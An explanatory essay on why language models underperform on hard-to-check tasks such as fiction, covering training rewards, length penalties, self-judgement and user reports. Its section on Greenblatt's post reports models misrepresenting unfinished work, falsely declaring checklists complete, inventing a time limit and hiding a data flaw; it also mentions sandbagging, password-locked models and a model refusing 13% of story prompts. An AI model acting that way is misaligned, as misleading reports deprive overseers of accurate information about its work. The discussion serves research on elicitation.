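# Underelicitation of language models on tasks that are hard to train for, such as creative writing and open-ended design

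## What underelicitation means, and which tasks are hard to train for

A language model is underelicited when it performs worse than it could with a better method of drawing out its abilities. People who test AI systems for dangerous skills worry about this because an underelicited model looks weaker than it is. Underelicitation may also occur in ordinary work such as fiction, page layout or product ideas, where no program can score the result.

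A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. When given a problem from a mathematics competition, it will typically try an approach, test the result on a small case, find a contradiction and start again another way, sometimes for many pages. When asked for a short story, the same model will often settle on a premise within a few lines, list the scenes and write the story straight through. It may plan so little because it cannot write a better story, or because it can but neither its training nor the request led it to try.

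A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. Self-checking is a step in which the model tests what it has produced, and backtracking is a step in which it drops one approach for another. Researchers have found that backtracking is rare in traces for writing tasks, but fiction does not rule out such steps. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) print a trace from a model they trained for the purpose. The model plans a fantasy tale, writes that the plan is too straightforward, and starts adding twists and a subplot.

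### How training produces the contrast

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes a great deal of fiction and criticism of fiction. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers first, then use preference training. In a common version of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that it is more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

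Reasoning models go through a further training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times. A program compares each final answer with the known correct answer, or runs the code against a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The basic method doesn't score the model's reasoning trace itself. Self-checking and backtracking become more common because traces that contain them end in correct answers more often.

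This stage is attractive because it costs less. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how automated checkers replace expensive human labelling. These checkers still reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, so how verifiable a task is is a matter of degree. A task is hard to train for when nobody can score its results cheaply and reliably enough to give a good training signal.

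A short story falls far below that standard. Wang and colleagues point out that creative writing has no single correct result and that readers judge it on originality, emotional effect and coherence. Developers can train a reward model to imitate those judgements, but Wang and colleagues consider this very hard in itself, and the reinforcement learning that follows needs many samples and much computing power. A program can check some aspects of a page layout, such as whether the page loads, whether any text runs off the edge and whether the colours have enough contrast, but these checks can't distinguish a dull page from a good one.

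Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, generalizes this into a rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions to one problem are easy to rank. A competition problem has the first four, though marking solutions only right or wrong does little to rank them. For a story, a developer can make checks fast and run many at once by using an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. But this doesn't make readers agree on what a good story is, and the judge's scores may track quality only loosely.

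Wei's rule suggests that training after pretraining will have done less to bring out a model's abilities on tasks that are hard to check. It doesn't imply that the model lacks those abilities, because the base model may have learned a good deal about storytelling, for example, from the stories in its training data.

### No agreed answer, costly checking, late feedback

Discussions of "unverifiable" tasks often run together three separate difficulties. They call for different remedies, so it is worth pulling them apart.

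Some tasks have no agreed answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes an extreme case, designed to be impossible. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and decided that the sun poem was always better. They then had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters judge which poem was better, without giving it this rule. Their method, which draws out a model's judgement without human labels, did no better than guessing. Answers could be checked with a word search and feedback was immediate, but the model had no information about the researchers' private preference, and more thinking could not have supplied it. Most disagreement about fiction is milder, but part of what looks like weakness in a story may be that it suits a different reader.

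Other tasks have a right answer that is hard to confirm. A specialist may need weeks to check whether a long mathematical proof is sound. According to *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the text of a talk that the research organisation Ought first gave in 2019, the central problem with delegation is that the person who asks knows less than the expert who answers, and so cannot easily check the work. Ought proposes splitting the evaluation into smaller questions until each is simple enough for the asker to judge directly.

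Some tasks are hard to train for because feedback arrives late. Ought reasonably counts raising a company's revenue as a closed task, because anyone can see whether revenue went up. But the result arrives months after the decision, which makes it of little use to a training process that needs thousands of scores a day. For decisions whose outcomes take years to appear, Ought recommends judging the process and the arguments instead.

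A short story is hard to train for mainly because it has no agreed right answer. Reading one takes a few minutes, but reading a million training attempts would take far too long. A novel has the added problem that even one attempt is slow to check. A product design can have all three problems, because its makers may disagree about what they want, testing it takes skilled people, and customers' reactions come after the launch. Ought gives the example of designing a great board game, which is presumably fun, but working out what fun means is part of the job. Training on a convenient number instead also has drawbacks. Ought observes that a news feed tuned for time spent on the page keeps people scrolling and does not show them what they would value most.

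### Capability and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to use an ability it has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, a scaffold (a surrounding program that steers repeated attempts), and several copies of the model that criticise one another. Light training is also a form of elicitation.

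UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Eli and Joel, in *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, call this kind of measure a compute-equivalent gain. UK AISI is concerned with cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, so the figure is not an estimate of gains on tasks such as writing short stories.

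A model's capability, then, is what it can do under the best method of drawing it out that a stated budget allows. The elicitation gap compares that best method with the default. For a set of methods M and a budget B:

gap(M, B) = [highest Q(m) among the methods m in M that cost no more than B] − Q(default)

Q is the quality of the output, by any chosen measure. A model has no single elicitation gap, because the gap depends on which methods are in M. Adding a method can raise the gap but never lower it. Two teams testing the same model, one with three prompts and the other with a month of engineering, may report very different gaps without either being wrong. A gap of zero over three prompts is weak evidence that the model can't do better. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes elicited new abilities from models long after release,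 so even a large M contains only the methods known at the time.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues that how generous M should be depends on whom the test is meant to represent. For cyber attacks, modest elicitation is enough if the test represents an unskilled attacker, but representing a sophisticated attacker takes repeated rounds of prompt design, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until the returns diminish. The same reasoning applies to creative work. A novelist at a chat window and a publisher with an engineering team have different resources for elicitation, so the same model has a different capability for each of them in the sense defined above.

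METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, ran preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It wanted to estimate how much modest extra elicitation would improve performance, so that evaluators could add a safety margin for improvements they had not made themselves. Such a margin makes sense when a program can score the task, but people disagree about how good a story is, so they would also disagree about the margin.

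### Revealing an ability or teaching one

The following example and its numbers are invented. Readers compare a model's stories with a fixed set of reference stories, without knowing who wrote each one.

| Most demanding method allowed | Model's story wins | Gain over default |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request (default) | 20% | none |
| Draft-and-revise prompt | 35% | 15 points |
| Training on 100 examples | 50% | 30 points |
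| Training on 100,000 examples | 60% | 40 points |

The 15-point gain from the prompt is the easiest to interpret. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the better stories came from an ability it already had but did not use when given the plain request. This inference does not fully hold when the model gets outside help. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model revised its answers to science, mathematics and coding questions after asking a stronger model yes/no questions. Ten or fewer one-bit replies closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. The small model's parameters did not change, but part of the judgement came from the stronger model. Similarly, if the draft-and-revise prompt in the example had included an editor's notes, some of the 15-point gain would have come from the editor.

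Training is harder to read. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, warn that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that more data can raise the score in both cases. Their proposal is to measure how much usable information the model takes in. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss on the first training example before it has learned from it, ℓ₂ its loss on the second after learning from the first, and so on up to n examples. Loss here is a measure of surprise, in bits. Let L be the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. Then the excess description length is:

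EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Suppose four examples take 10, 7, 6 and 6 bits to encode, and the finished model needs 6 bits per fresh example. The EDL is then 29 − 24 = 5 bits. Random labels give an EDL of about zero, because nothing in them helps with fresh examples.

Elicitation should need few bits. If a model can already write a story in 1,024 ways and only needs to learn which one the user wants, ten bits are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Teaching, by contrast, has to add structure that the model never had. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect that, as the data grows, the information gained per example will fall steadily under elicitation, but under teaching may rise before it falls. They also report, from companion experiments, that teaching a model multiplication beforehand turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information the task required by a factor of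 roughly 10 to 100.

Other experiments also found that unlocking an ability can take very little. *Bits That Count* reports cases in which a few bits in a single example unlocked a large share of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. It is hard to see how a hundred numbers could store a new skill, so most of what appeared must have been in the model already.

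On this evidence, the step from 35% to 50% in the invented example looks mostly like elicitation, though this is less certain than for the prompt's gain. A hundred stories contain far more text than a hundred sums, so a small number of examples can still contain a lot of information. Models also pick up format quickly, as Donoway and colleagues caution, and if the readers like longer stories, a model that has only learned to write at length will win more often. The experiments in *Bits That Count* also don't cover fiction; their tasks range from arithmetic and science questions to reading comprehension and instruction following.

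The last ten points took a thousand times as much data. The extra data may have taught the model something new, but the win rate alone cannot prove it, since slow gains at the end of a curve are consistent with both teaching and elicitation. The information curve might distinguish the two. Either way, 100,000 examples is too many for light training, so the defensible elicitation gap is 30 points, of which 15 are secure.

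### Four causes of a weak result

Goemans and colleagues divide underelicitation into a prosaic kind, in which evaluators do not try hard enough, and sandbagging, in which the model underperforms for strategic reasons. Sandbagging is not the subject here and has its own literature. For example, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide abilities behind a password. When a model writes a flat story, there are three possible explanations more ordinary than sandbagging.

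The model may lack the ability, in which case no method within the budget will help much. It may have the ability but make little effort, stopping at the first workable premise. Asking for a second draft or a different premise should then improve the result. Or it may choose badly among its own candidates. If each story in the invented example has a 20% chance of beating the reference, and ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A perfect selector would reach that rate, while a random one would stay at 20%, so the extra attempts would not help. Drafts from one model tend to resemble one another, so 89% is too high, but the gap between the two selectors can still be wide.

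These causes overlap, because telling a good draft from a bad one is also an ability. A model might be able to write the better story but unable to recognise it. Whoever runs the test has to decide which cause is responsible, and METR warns in its evaluation guide that mistakes are possible in both directions. Evaluators will overestimate the model if they treat a real limitation as a fluke and correct for it, and underestimate it if they mistake an easily fixable failure for a real limitation.

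## Theoretical reasons why a model may settle for its first idea

Several theories predict that a model will stop early on a story, but they disagree about whether it could do better.

### How much credit training gives for a better story

In reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, the model usually writes a group of answers to one prompt, perhaps sixteen, and a reward model or LLM judge scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage, and the reasoning traces that led to them, more likely. A habit such as trying a second premise will therefore become more common only if the resulting stories tend to score above their group's average.

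Suppose that true quality and the judge's score both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. Then:

score = ρ × quality + noise

If the noise is unrelated to the extra reasoning, reasoning that improves true quality by d standard deviations raises the score by ρd on average. When d is 0.3 and the judge's ρ is 0.3, the score rises by only 0.09. In mathematics, where a program checks the answer, ρ is close to 1, so the same improvement raises the score by almost 0.3.

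The smaller gain is also harder to distinguish from noise. A revised story would outscore an unrevised one about 52.5% of the time, compared with 58% under a perfect judge. For the average gain to reach twice its standard error, training would need about 990 revised and 990 unrevised stories, instead of 89 of each.

This makes learning slow, but it does not make a model stop early, because revising still raises the score by 0.09 on average. For the model to learn to stop early, training must also penalize length. With a penalty of 0.1 per revision, revising lowers the score by 0.01 on average for the story and raises it by 0.2 for the mathematics problem. Later revisions probably help less. In *Writer-R1* (2026), two models rewrote texts using a scoring rubric, and most of the improvement came within three rounds, counting the first draft. If a second revision adds 0.15 and a third 0.075,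 a model should learn to revise twice when trained with a perfect judge, and not at all when trained with a judge whose ρ is 0.3.

Here, ρ has to be measured among drafts of the same story, where a high value is harder to reach. A judge could easily tell a prize-winning story from a beginner's and still fail to rank sixteen drafts by one model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used a cheap grader in place of an expert one to train on 1,000-word stories, and its design goal was for the two graders to agree on advantage, whatever their absolute scores.

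### Whether developers put a cost on length

Developers often train reasoning models with a length penalty, which the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes as a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. When a task has a right answer, a developer can keep the penalty from outweighing correctness. In *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer of length L earns 1 − γL, where γ is very small, and a wrong answer earns 0. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a related penalty for a small model. As long as the penalty's weight is below 1, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one at any length.

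Even in mathematics, accuracy collapses if a length penalty is so heavy that long correct answers get almost no reward, according to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025). But this is avoidable. In *DLER* (2025), NVIDIA researchers cut output length by over 70% and still achieved higher accuracy than earlier shortening methods.

Stories have no right answer, so a small length penalty can change which of two stories scores higher. If a carefully planned story scores 0.62 and a hasty one 0.60, an extra penalty of 0.03 on the first reverses their order. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this kind of reversal happens. They took answers stored during training on open-ended tasks and applied the same length penalty to the original graded scores and to versions reduced to pass or fail. The penalty changed the sign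 of the advantage in 11.73% of cases with graded scores and 0.30% with pass-or-fail scores.

NVIDIA's experience counts against the simplest version of the training-credit account, in which a noisy judge is enough to keep reasoning traces short. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a judge model compared pairs of final answers to chat prompts without seeing the traces. The responses still grew rapidly, mostly in the traces. Training with an imperfect judge therefore still rewarded longer thinking enough to make it more common. Weng and colleagues also found that, without a length penalty, one model's average output on their tests rose from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens (words or parts of words).

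NVIDIA regarded much of the extra thinking as redundant, because chat prompts don't usually need it, so it added a length penalty. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Within each group, the answer with the shortest trace gained half a point over the one with the longest, and another half point if its score was in the top fifth. If we assume that scores for drafts of one story have a standard deviation of half a point, the first half point alone is worth one standard deviation, far more than the 0.09 that a revision earned above. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure how good a story is. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that reasoning and answers grew again during training, so the developers raised length penalties in the part of training that a judge scored.

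Weng and colleagues tested how such penalties affect fiction. Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised a small Qwen model's score on a creative writing benchmark from 16.5 to 48.2. The score was 42.5 with NVIDIA's method and 45.5 with another existing method, so these cruder penalties lost three to six points of the 32-point gain. With both, output across all the tests was about a third shorter. Weng and colleagues' own, more careful method gives a bonus for brevity only to answers that already have a positive advantage, and it lost none of the gain, scoring 50.5.

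The choice of judge made a much larger difference. With an LLM judge in place of the reward model and no length penalty, the creative writing score reached only 23.5. This is consistent with the idea that training depends heavily on ρ, but it is not conclusive, because GPT-4.1 scored the benchmark and the reward model's preferences may simply be closer to GPT-4.1's than the LLM judge's are.

Not every developer penalizes a model for thinking about a story. *EvoRubric* (2026), which trains models on open-ended tasks with scoring rubrics, applies a penalty only from 4,096 tokens, which leaves room to plan and redraft a short story. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) suggests that a penalty might be hard to balance for long-form writing, and reports a trial only on a yes/no task about stories, where it worked well. Reward models also tend to favour longer answers, as *Tackling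 Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes, so a model can earn more reward by writing a longer story without thinking for longer.

The training-credit account therefore applies only where developers penalize length on tasks that a judge scores. In those cases it is plausible, and it implies underelicitation, because the model would have learned to stop while it could still improve its answer.

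### Why more drafts may not help

A model that compares several premises before it writes needs a judge too, and this time the judge is the model itself. Let ρ now be the correlation between the model's own judgement and true quality. The model writes n drafts, whose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and keeps the one it scores highest. This is best-of-n selection. The winner's expected score is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, written here as M(n). Each point of score corresponds on average to only ρ points of quality, so:

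expected gain in quality = ρ × M(n)

| Drafts | Perfect judgement (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

If a model's judgement of its drafts has a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 with their actual quality, choosing its favourite of sixteen drafts improves quality by about half a standard deviation on average. Going from eight drafts to sixteen doubles the work and adds only 0.1 standard deviations. With perfect judgement, choosing between two drafts would gain slightly more than choosing among sixteen does at ρ = 0.3, at 0.56 standard deviations.

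Real gains are likely to be smaller than those in the table, which treats the drafts as independent. If three quarters of the variance in quality comes from what all the drafts share, the differences between them have half the standard deviation, and every gain in the table halves at the same ρ. Preference training could reduce the gains further by lowering ρ, if the people who compared answers favoured familiar-sounding text and the model learned the same preference.

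A low ρ is a limit of ability, specifically the ability to judge drafts. If a user tells the model to write sixteen drafts, it will do sixteen times the work but still choose one that is only modestly better than average, so it loses little by stopping after one. A skilled editor might still find a very good story among the sixteen.

This conclusion depends on ρ staying low no matter how the user asks for the judgement. Asking the model to compare drafts in pairs, or to list the clichés in each, might raise ρ. In that case, the poor selection would itself be a form of underelicitation.

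### Next-token training and planning ahead

Both arguments so far assume that the model can produce drafts worth choosing between. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary next-token training makes this hard, because some writing requires deciding in advance what comes later. One of their examples is a riddle about what kind of shoes spies wear. The riddle's writer had to think of the answer, "sneakers", before writing the question.

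They built four small tasks with this property, so that a program could check every output:

- In Sibling Discovery, the model learns a network of parents and children from examples. It must then name two children of the same parent, followed by the parent, which plays the part of the punchline.
- In Triangle Discovery, it must name three points that all connect to one another in a network it has learned.
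- In Circle Construction and Line Construction, it must write a scrambled list of links that someone could rearrange into a closed loop or a single line. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to devising a conflict that can be resolved, and they do not count a list as new if it only swaps the names.

The measure, algorithmic creativity, is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. A model that writes 100 sequences scores 20% if 40 are valid, 25 of those are absent from the training data, and five of those 25 are repeats.

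The Sibling Discovery task shows why next-token training is a poor way to teach a model to plan ahead. Each training example lists two siblings and then their parent, so the model quickly learns to predict the parent as the node connected to both siblings. After that, nothing in training pushes it to choose a parent first. It has to learn which siblings go together so that it can predict the second from the first. With m parents and n children each, learning to choose the parent first takes on the order of m × n examples, while learning the pairs takes on the order of m × n². For 100 parents with 50 children each, that is roughly 5,000 examples compared with 250,000.

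Nagarajan and colleagues tried two alternatives to next-token training. In teacherless training, the model predicts all the tokens of a sequence without seeing the correct earlier ones. Mixing this with next-token training raised the algorithmic creativity of Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks. Teacherless training did little or nothing for small models. A diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several steps, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. When next-token training did badly, it was usually because the model repeated its training data.

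Nagarajan and colleagues also changed where the randomness comes in. Normally a program adds it at the output, where it draws each token at random, favouring likelier ones. In seed-conditioning, they put a meaningless random string before every training example, then gave the trained model new strings. The outputs then varied even when the program always took the likeliest token. Without seeds, the Gemma model had almost no algorithmic creativity, because it kept giving the same few answers. The researchers suggest that a seed lets the model commit to one plan at the start instead of keeping many possible plans open at every token. They say they don't understand why arbitrary strings work. In the smaller model, part of seed-conditioning's advantage over ordinary sampling on the discovery tasks came from a common setting that restricts the randomness of ordinary sampling.

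These tasks are very different from writing fiction. When the researchers tried teacherless training on news summaries, the larger models' summaries became slightly more varied at the same quality on one dataset, but not reliably on the other. They also expect the gap between the methods to narrow as training data grows, so it may be smaller for large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Their argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning or reasoning traces, though they doubt that writing out candidates one by one can search a very large space.

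A reasoning trace might still avoid part of the problem. A model that writes a riddle's answer in its trace before composing the question is doing the equivalent of naming the parent before the siblings, which Nagarajan and colleagues expect to suit next-token learning better. Reordering doesn't help with their other three tasks, where every part depends on all the others. If their theory carries over to fiction, asking for a plan should help more with a mystery, where the solution settles much of the rest, than with a story whose parts all have to be worked out together. Any weakness that planning can't fix would be a lack of ability, since the model never learned the skill.

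### How long a model ought to reason

Reasoning traces on stories look short partly because traces in mathematics are long, so it matters why long reasoning helps in mathematics. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats a question as a choice among N possible answers. It argues that the error in a single choice among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. A chain of thought, meaning reasoning written out in steps, replaces one large choice with several small ones. This can lower the total error, because the errors of the small choices only add while their numbers of options multiply to reach N.

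When d = 2, error is proportional to the number of options. A direct choice among 1,000 answers has an error of 1,000 units, while three successive choices among ten have a total error of 30. Error is lowest with e^(d/2) options per step, here about 2.7, which takes about seven steps and gives an error of 19. Reasoning for more steps than is optimal increases the error. For example, splitting a choice between two answers into two redundant steps raises its error from 2 units to 2.8. The theory also predicts that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models improve.

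To test this, Nadgir and colleagues prompted two models to reason at different lengths about mathematics problems, from showing only the important steps to checking every step twice. Errors were generally lowest at intermediate lengths. No reasoning length was clearly best for the hardest competition problems, and the researchers don't regard the evidence as definitive.

The theory assumes one correct answer per question and a model that already knows which next steps are plausible. Nadgir and colleagues say that it may not fully capture divergent tasks such as creative writing, where the acceptable answers may be as numerous as the possible prompts. Having so many acceptable answers justifies short traces only when the user would be happy with any acceptable story. Far fewer stories would satisfy a user who wants an unusually good one. The theory doesn't cover that case either, because it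 assumes that the correct answer is also the most common one in the training data, and an original story is not.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The decomposition theory makes no clear prediction about stories. The other three theories do, and their predictions differ most about what happens when someone makes the model do more work.

| Experiment | Training gave too little credit | The model judges its drafts badly | The model never learned to plan ahead |
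|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for several premises and a revision | Clear gain | Little gain | Gain mainly where the ending can come first |
| Let skilled readers choose among its drafts | Little better than the model's own choice | Much better than the model's own choice | Little gain, because the drafts are too alike |
| Retrain with a better judge and no length penalty | Longer traces and better stories | Better stories if its own judgement improves | Unclear, since the theory covers only supervised training |

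More than one explanation may apply to the same model, so mixed results are likely. For example, a model could benefit somewhat from writing a second draft and still fail to pick its best one.

The results also depend on the judge. If an LLM judge with a ρ of 0.3 scores the stories, a true improvement of 0.3 standard deviations appears as 0.09, and an experimenter would need about a thousand stories in each condition to detect it. With only a few dozen, a finding of no improvement would not rule out any column of the table.

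## Reports from people who use models on hard-to-check work

People who use models for writing and research have tried rough versions of these experiments in their work. They rarely count results or compare conditions, but some have tried hard to get good work from the models and describe in detail what happened.

### A complaint that models barely try

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, often leaves language models running unsupervised on large programming and research projects. In April 2026 he described the results, mostly from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He writes that models seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing.

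Most of Greenblatt's post is about a different problem, models overselling unfinished work. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new structure. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and in its summary it described this as a way to keep older code working. A model can have either fault without the other. For example, it could hand over a hasty story and admit that it made little effort. Greenblatt thinks the two faults are related but have partly separate causes. His detailed examples come from programming and research, so his claim about writing rests on a general impression.

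He expects that overselling comes mainly from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. If a grader rewards work that looks complete, a model can get a higher reward by skipping a difficult part and not mentioning it. He also suspects that something in training, such as a length penalty, encouraged models to finish early. His explanation resembles the training-credit account, but he proposes it to explain why models abandon long projects rather than why they write flat stories.

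One of his examples does show a model failing to use an ability it had. He had models build a set of questions that each took several steps to answer, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, but it pointed out the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. In many other cases, he says, it isn't clear how much of the failure came from a lack of ability. For example, models often relax the constraints of a difficult task, and he thinks this is partly because they don't understand the constraints and partly because they don't check whether the change is reasonable.

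As remedies, Greenblatt made the model work through a checklist before finishing, had another copy of the model review the work, and blocked the model from stopping until it declared the checklist complete. Opus 4.5 sometimes falsely declared it complete, or told the reviewer that it had run out of time when there was no time limit. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive checks. Greenblatt estimates that measures tailored to specific problems resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. These measures depended on his own judgement of what was going wrong, and he says that reviewers work much less well on tasks that are very hard to check.

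The reviewers' ratings could also correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better.

He gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, these problems would be much smaller or no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would have almost disappeared by then. Both estimates assume that the new models are given tasks as hard for them as his were for the old models. He thought similar problems would very likely persist where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it, which is true of much literary fiction.

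In a reply to Greenblatt, Dai distinguished AI that makes little effort from AI that tries hard but isn't good enough. Dai was discussing AI safety research, and suggested that lack of ability could be the more serious danger there. People easily notice low effort, but a model that tries hard and fails may produce solutions that look good both to people and to itself. If Dai is right, users' complaints will overrepresent low effort, because a user who receives a polished but mistaken strategy memo may never discover the mistake.

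### When a setting reduces the effort

Some complaints about low effort have simpler causes, such as a changed setting or a software bug. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on 4 March 2026 because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could raise the setting themselves, but most didn't, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug also kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the resulting complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

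These changes happened in the weeks before Greenblatt's post, and he had used Claude Code for some of his work. They can't explain everything he saw, because they didn't affect Opus 4.5. But a product setting, a habit from training and a lack of ability can all produce the same flat paragraph, so a user can't identify the cause from the text alone. Reports like his also can't show how common these problems are. Greenblatt says his unusually hard tasks probably make the problems more common, and satisfied users have less reason to write a post.

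Similar complaints followed the release of Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* explains that the model now decides how much to think about each question, a feature called adaptive thinking. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, complained that the model often treated prompts that didn't involve math or code as needing little effort, and gave worse answers to them. *Claude Opus 4.7 Adaptive Thinking Criticized* (Blockchain News, 2026) reports his complaint secondhand and gives no examples.

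A small test by the journalist Kelsey Piper supports this. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Zvi's collection of early reactions to the model, reproduces her account. She gave Opus 4.7 a thousand words from the opening of an unpublished spy novel of hers and asked who wrote them. When she used the API with thinking set to maximum, the model named her in all five attempts. In the chat product it was unreliable and seemed to get the answer only if she pressed it to think more. On this prose task, which had an answer she could check, more thinking drew out an ability that the chat product often left unused, although recognising a writer's style is very different from writing well.

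Reactions to Opus 4.7's fiction are mixed. One user told Zvi that its creative writing was worse than its predecessor's but its plotting was better. It ranked second for creative writing on Arena, where people vote between models' answers, and its predecessor ranked third. On a short-story benchmark, it refused 13% of the prompts and did slightly better than its predecessor on the rest. Another user found it more likely to admit failure than to pretend it had succeeded, but also less creative so far. If that impression is correct, models can improve on one of Greenblatt's complaints, overselling, without improving on the other, lack of invention.

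### A dispute over flash fiction

In 2025, a writer who had taught flash fiction (very short stories) and edited a flash fiction journal tested a DeepSeek model. The prompt named a demanding magazine and told the model to think carefully and try its best. The model wrote about a grieving woman whose shadow comes loose from her feet. The writer judged that the model did not even seem to be trying and had made the most obvious choice at every level, from the theme of grief and the shadow that stood for it down to the individual words.

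Another experienced user objected that nobody writes fiction from a short request with no planning, no choice among ideas and no revision. This user instead had GPT-4.5 describe what makes flash fiction good, read several published stories, list 20 ideas, choose and outline one, write it, and then criticise and rewrite it line by line. The model produced a story about a gardener who buries the objects that haunt the townspeople, until the soil begins to return them.

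The critic thought this was no better. It was about grief again, used burial as a metaphor for grief, and ended on a punchy single line. The critic thought more rounds of revision would not help, because the problem was the way the model judged improvements, and each round brought the story closer to the most typical choice. This is the argument about a low ρ from a reader's point of view.

The other user answered that most of the published stories in the prompt were about death, which could explain the theme. The model's list also included a funeral told from an animal's point of view, which this user found promising, but the model chose the gardener. When the user told it to avoid grief and death, it proposed a story about a parking attendant who arranges romances by deciding where strangers park. So the model could produce less obvious premises, and part of the weakness may have been in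 how it chose among them. The user added that a fair comparison would take the best of a hundred such sessions, since a magazine prints only a few of the hundreds or thousands of stories it receives.

The critic did not accept that planning was essential. The critic had drafted some of their own published stories in one sitting, with no idea in advance, and those drafts were at about 80% of their final quality. The critic's favourites among AI fiction included a Claude model's story about pigeons that build a civilization on top of skyscrapers. It apparently came from a one-sentence request to imitate a story by Donald Barthelme. Asking a model to imitate an unusual story may therefore improve its writing more than a long procedure would, although a different language model wrote this one.

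Two people judged a handful of stories, and both knew that a language model had written them, so their disagreement doesn't show whether planning helps. It is a reason to test the choice of premise and the revision separately, because the long prompt changed both.

### Poetry before and after chat training

Gwern, the user who defended the longer prompt, had also followed models' poetry for several years. *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* describes how Gwern asked successive models to finish William Empson's poem "This Last Pain", which begins with the damned knowing the bliss they have missed. In 2022 the early GPT-3 models followed instructions badly and could not rhyme reliably, but their verses were dark and inventive. OpenAI then released davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which Gwern found could rhyme but do little else. Their completions were bland and sentimental. In one, davinci-003 wrote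 that the pain could be softened "by a gentle, loving mind".

Gwern could not fix this, gave up, and eventually called the problem mode collapse, meaning that a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. The poetry recovered only in late 2024 and 2025. Gwern attributes the recovery mainly to reasoning models and developers' fixes to preference training, and less to general progress, but says it is unclear how much each contributed. In Gwern's account, reasoning lets a model revise and write out unusual material to work from before it answers, and the training fixes make it possible for the model to depart from its bland default at all.

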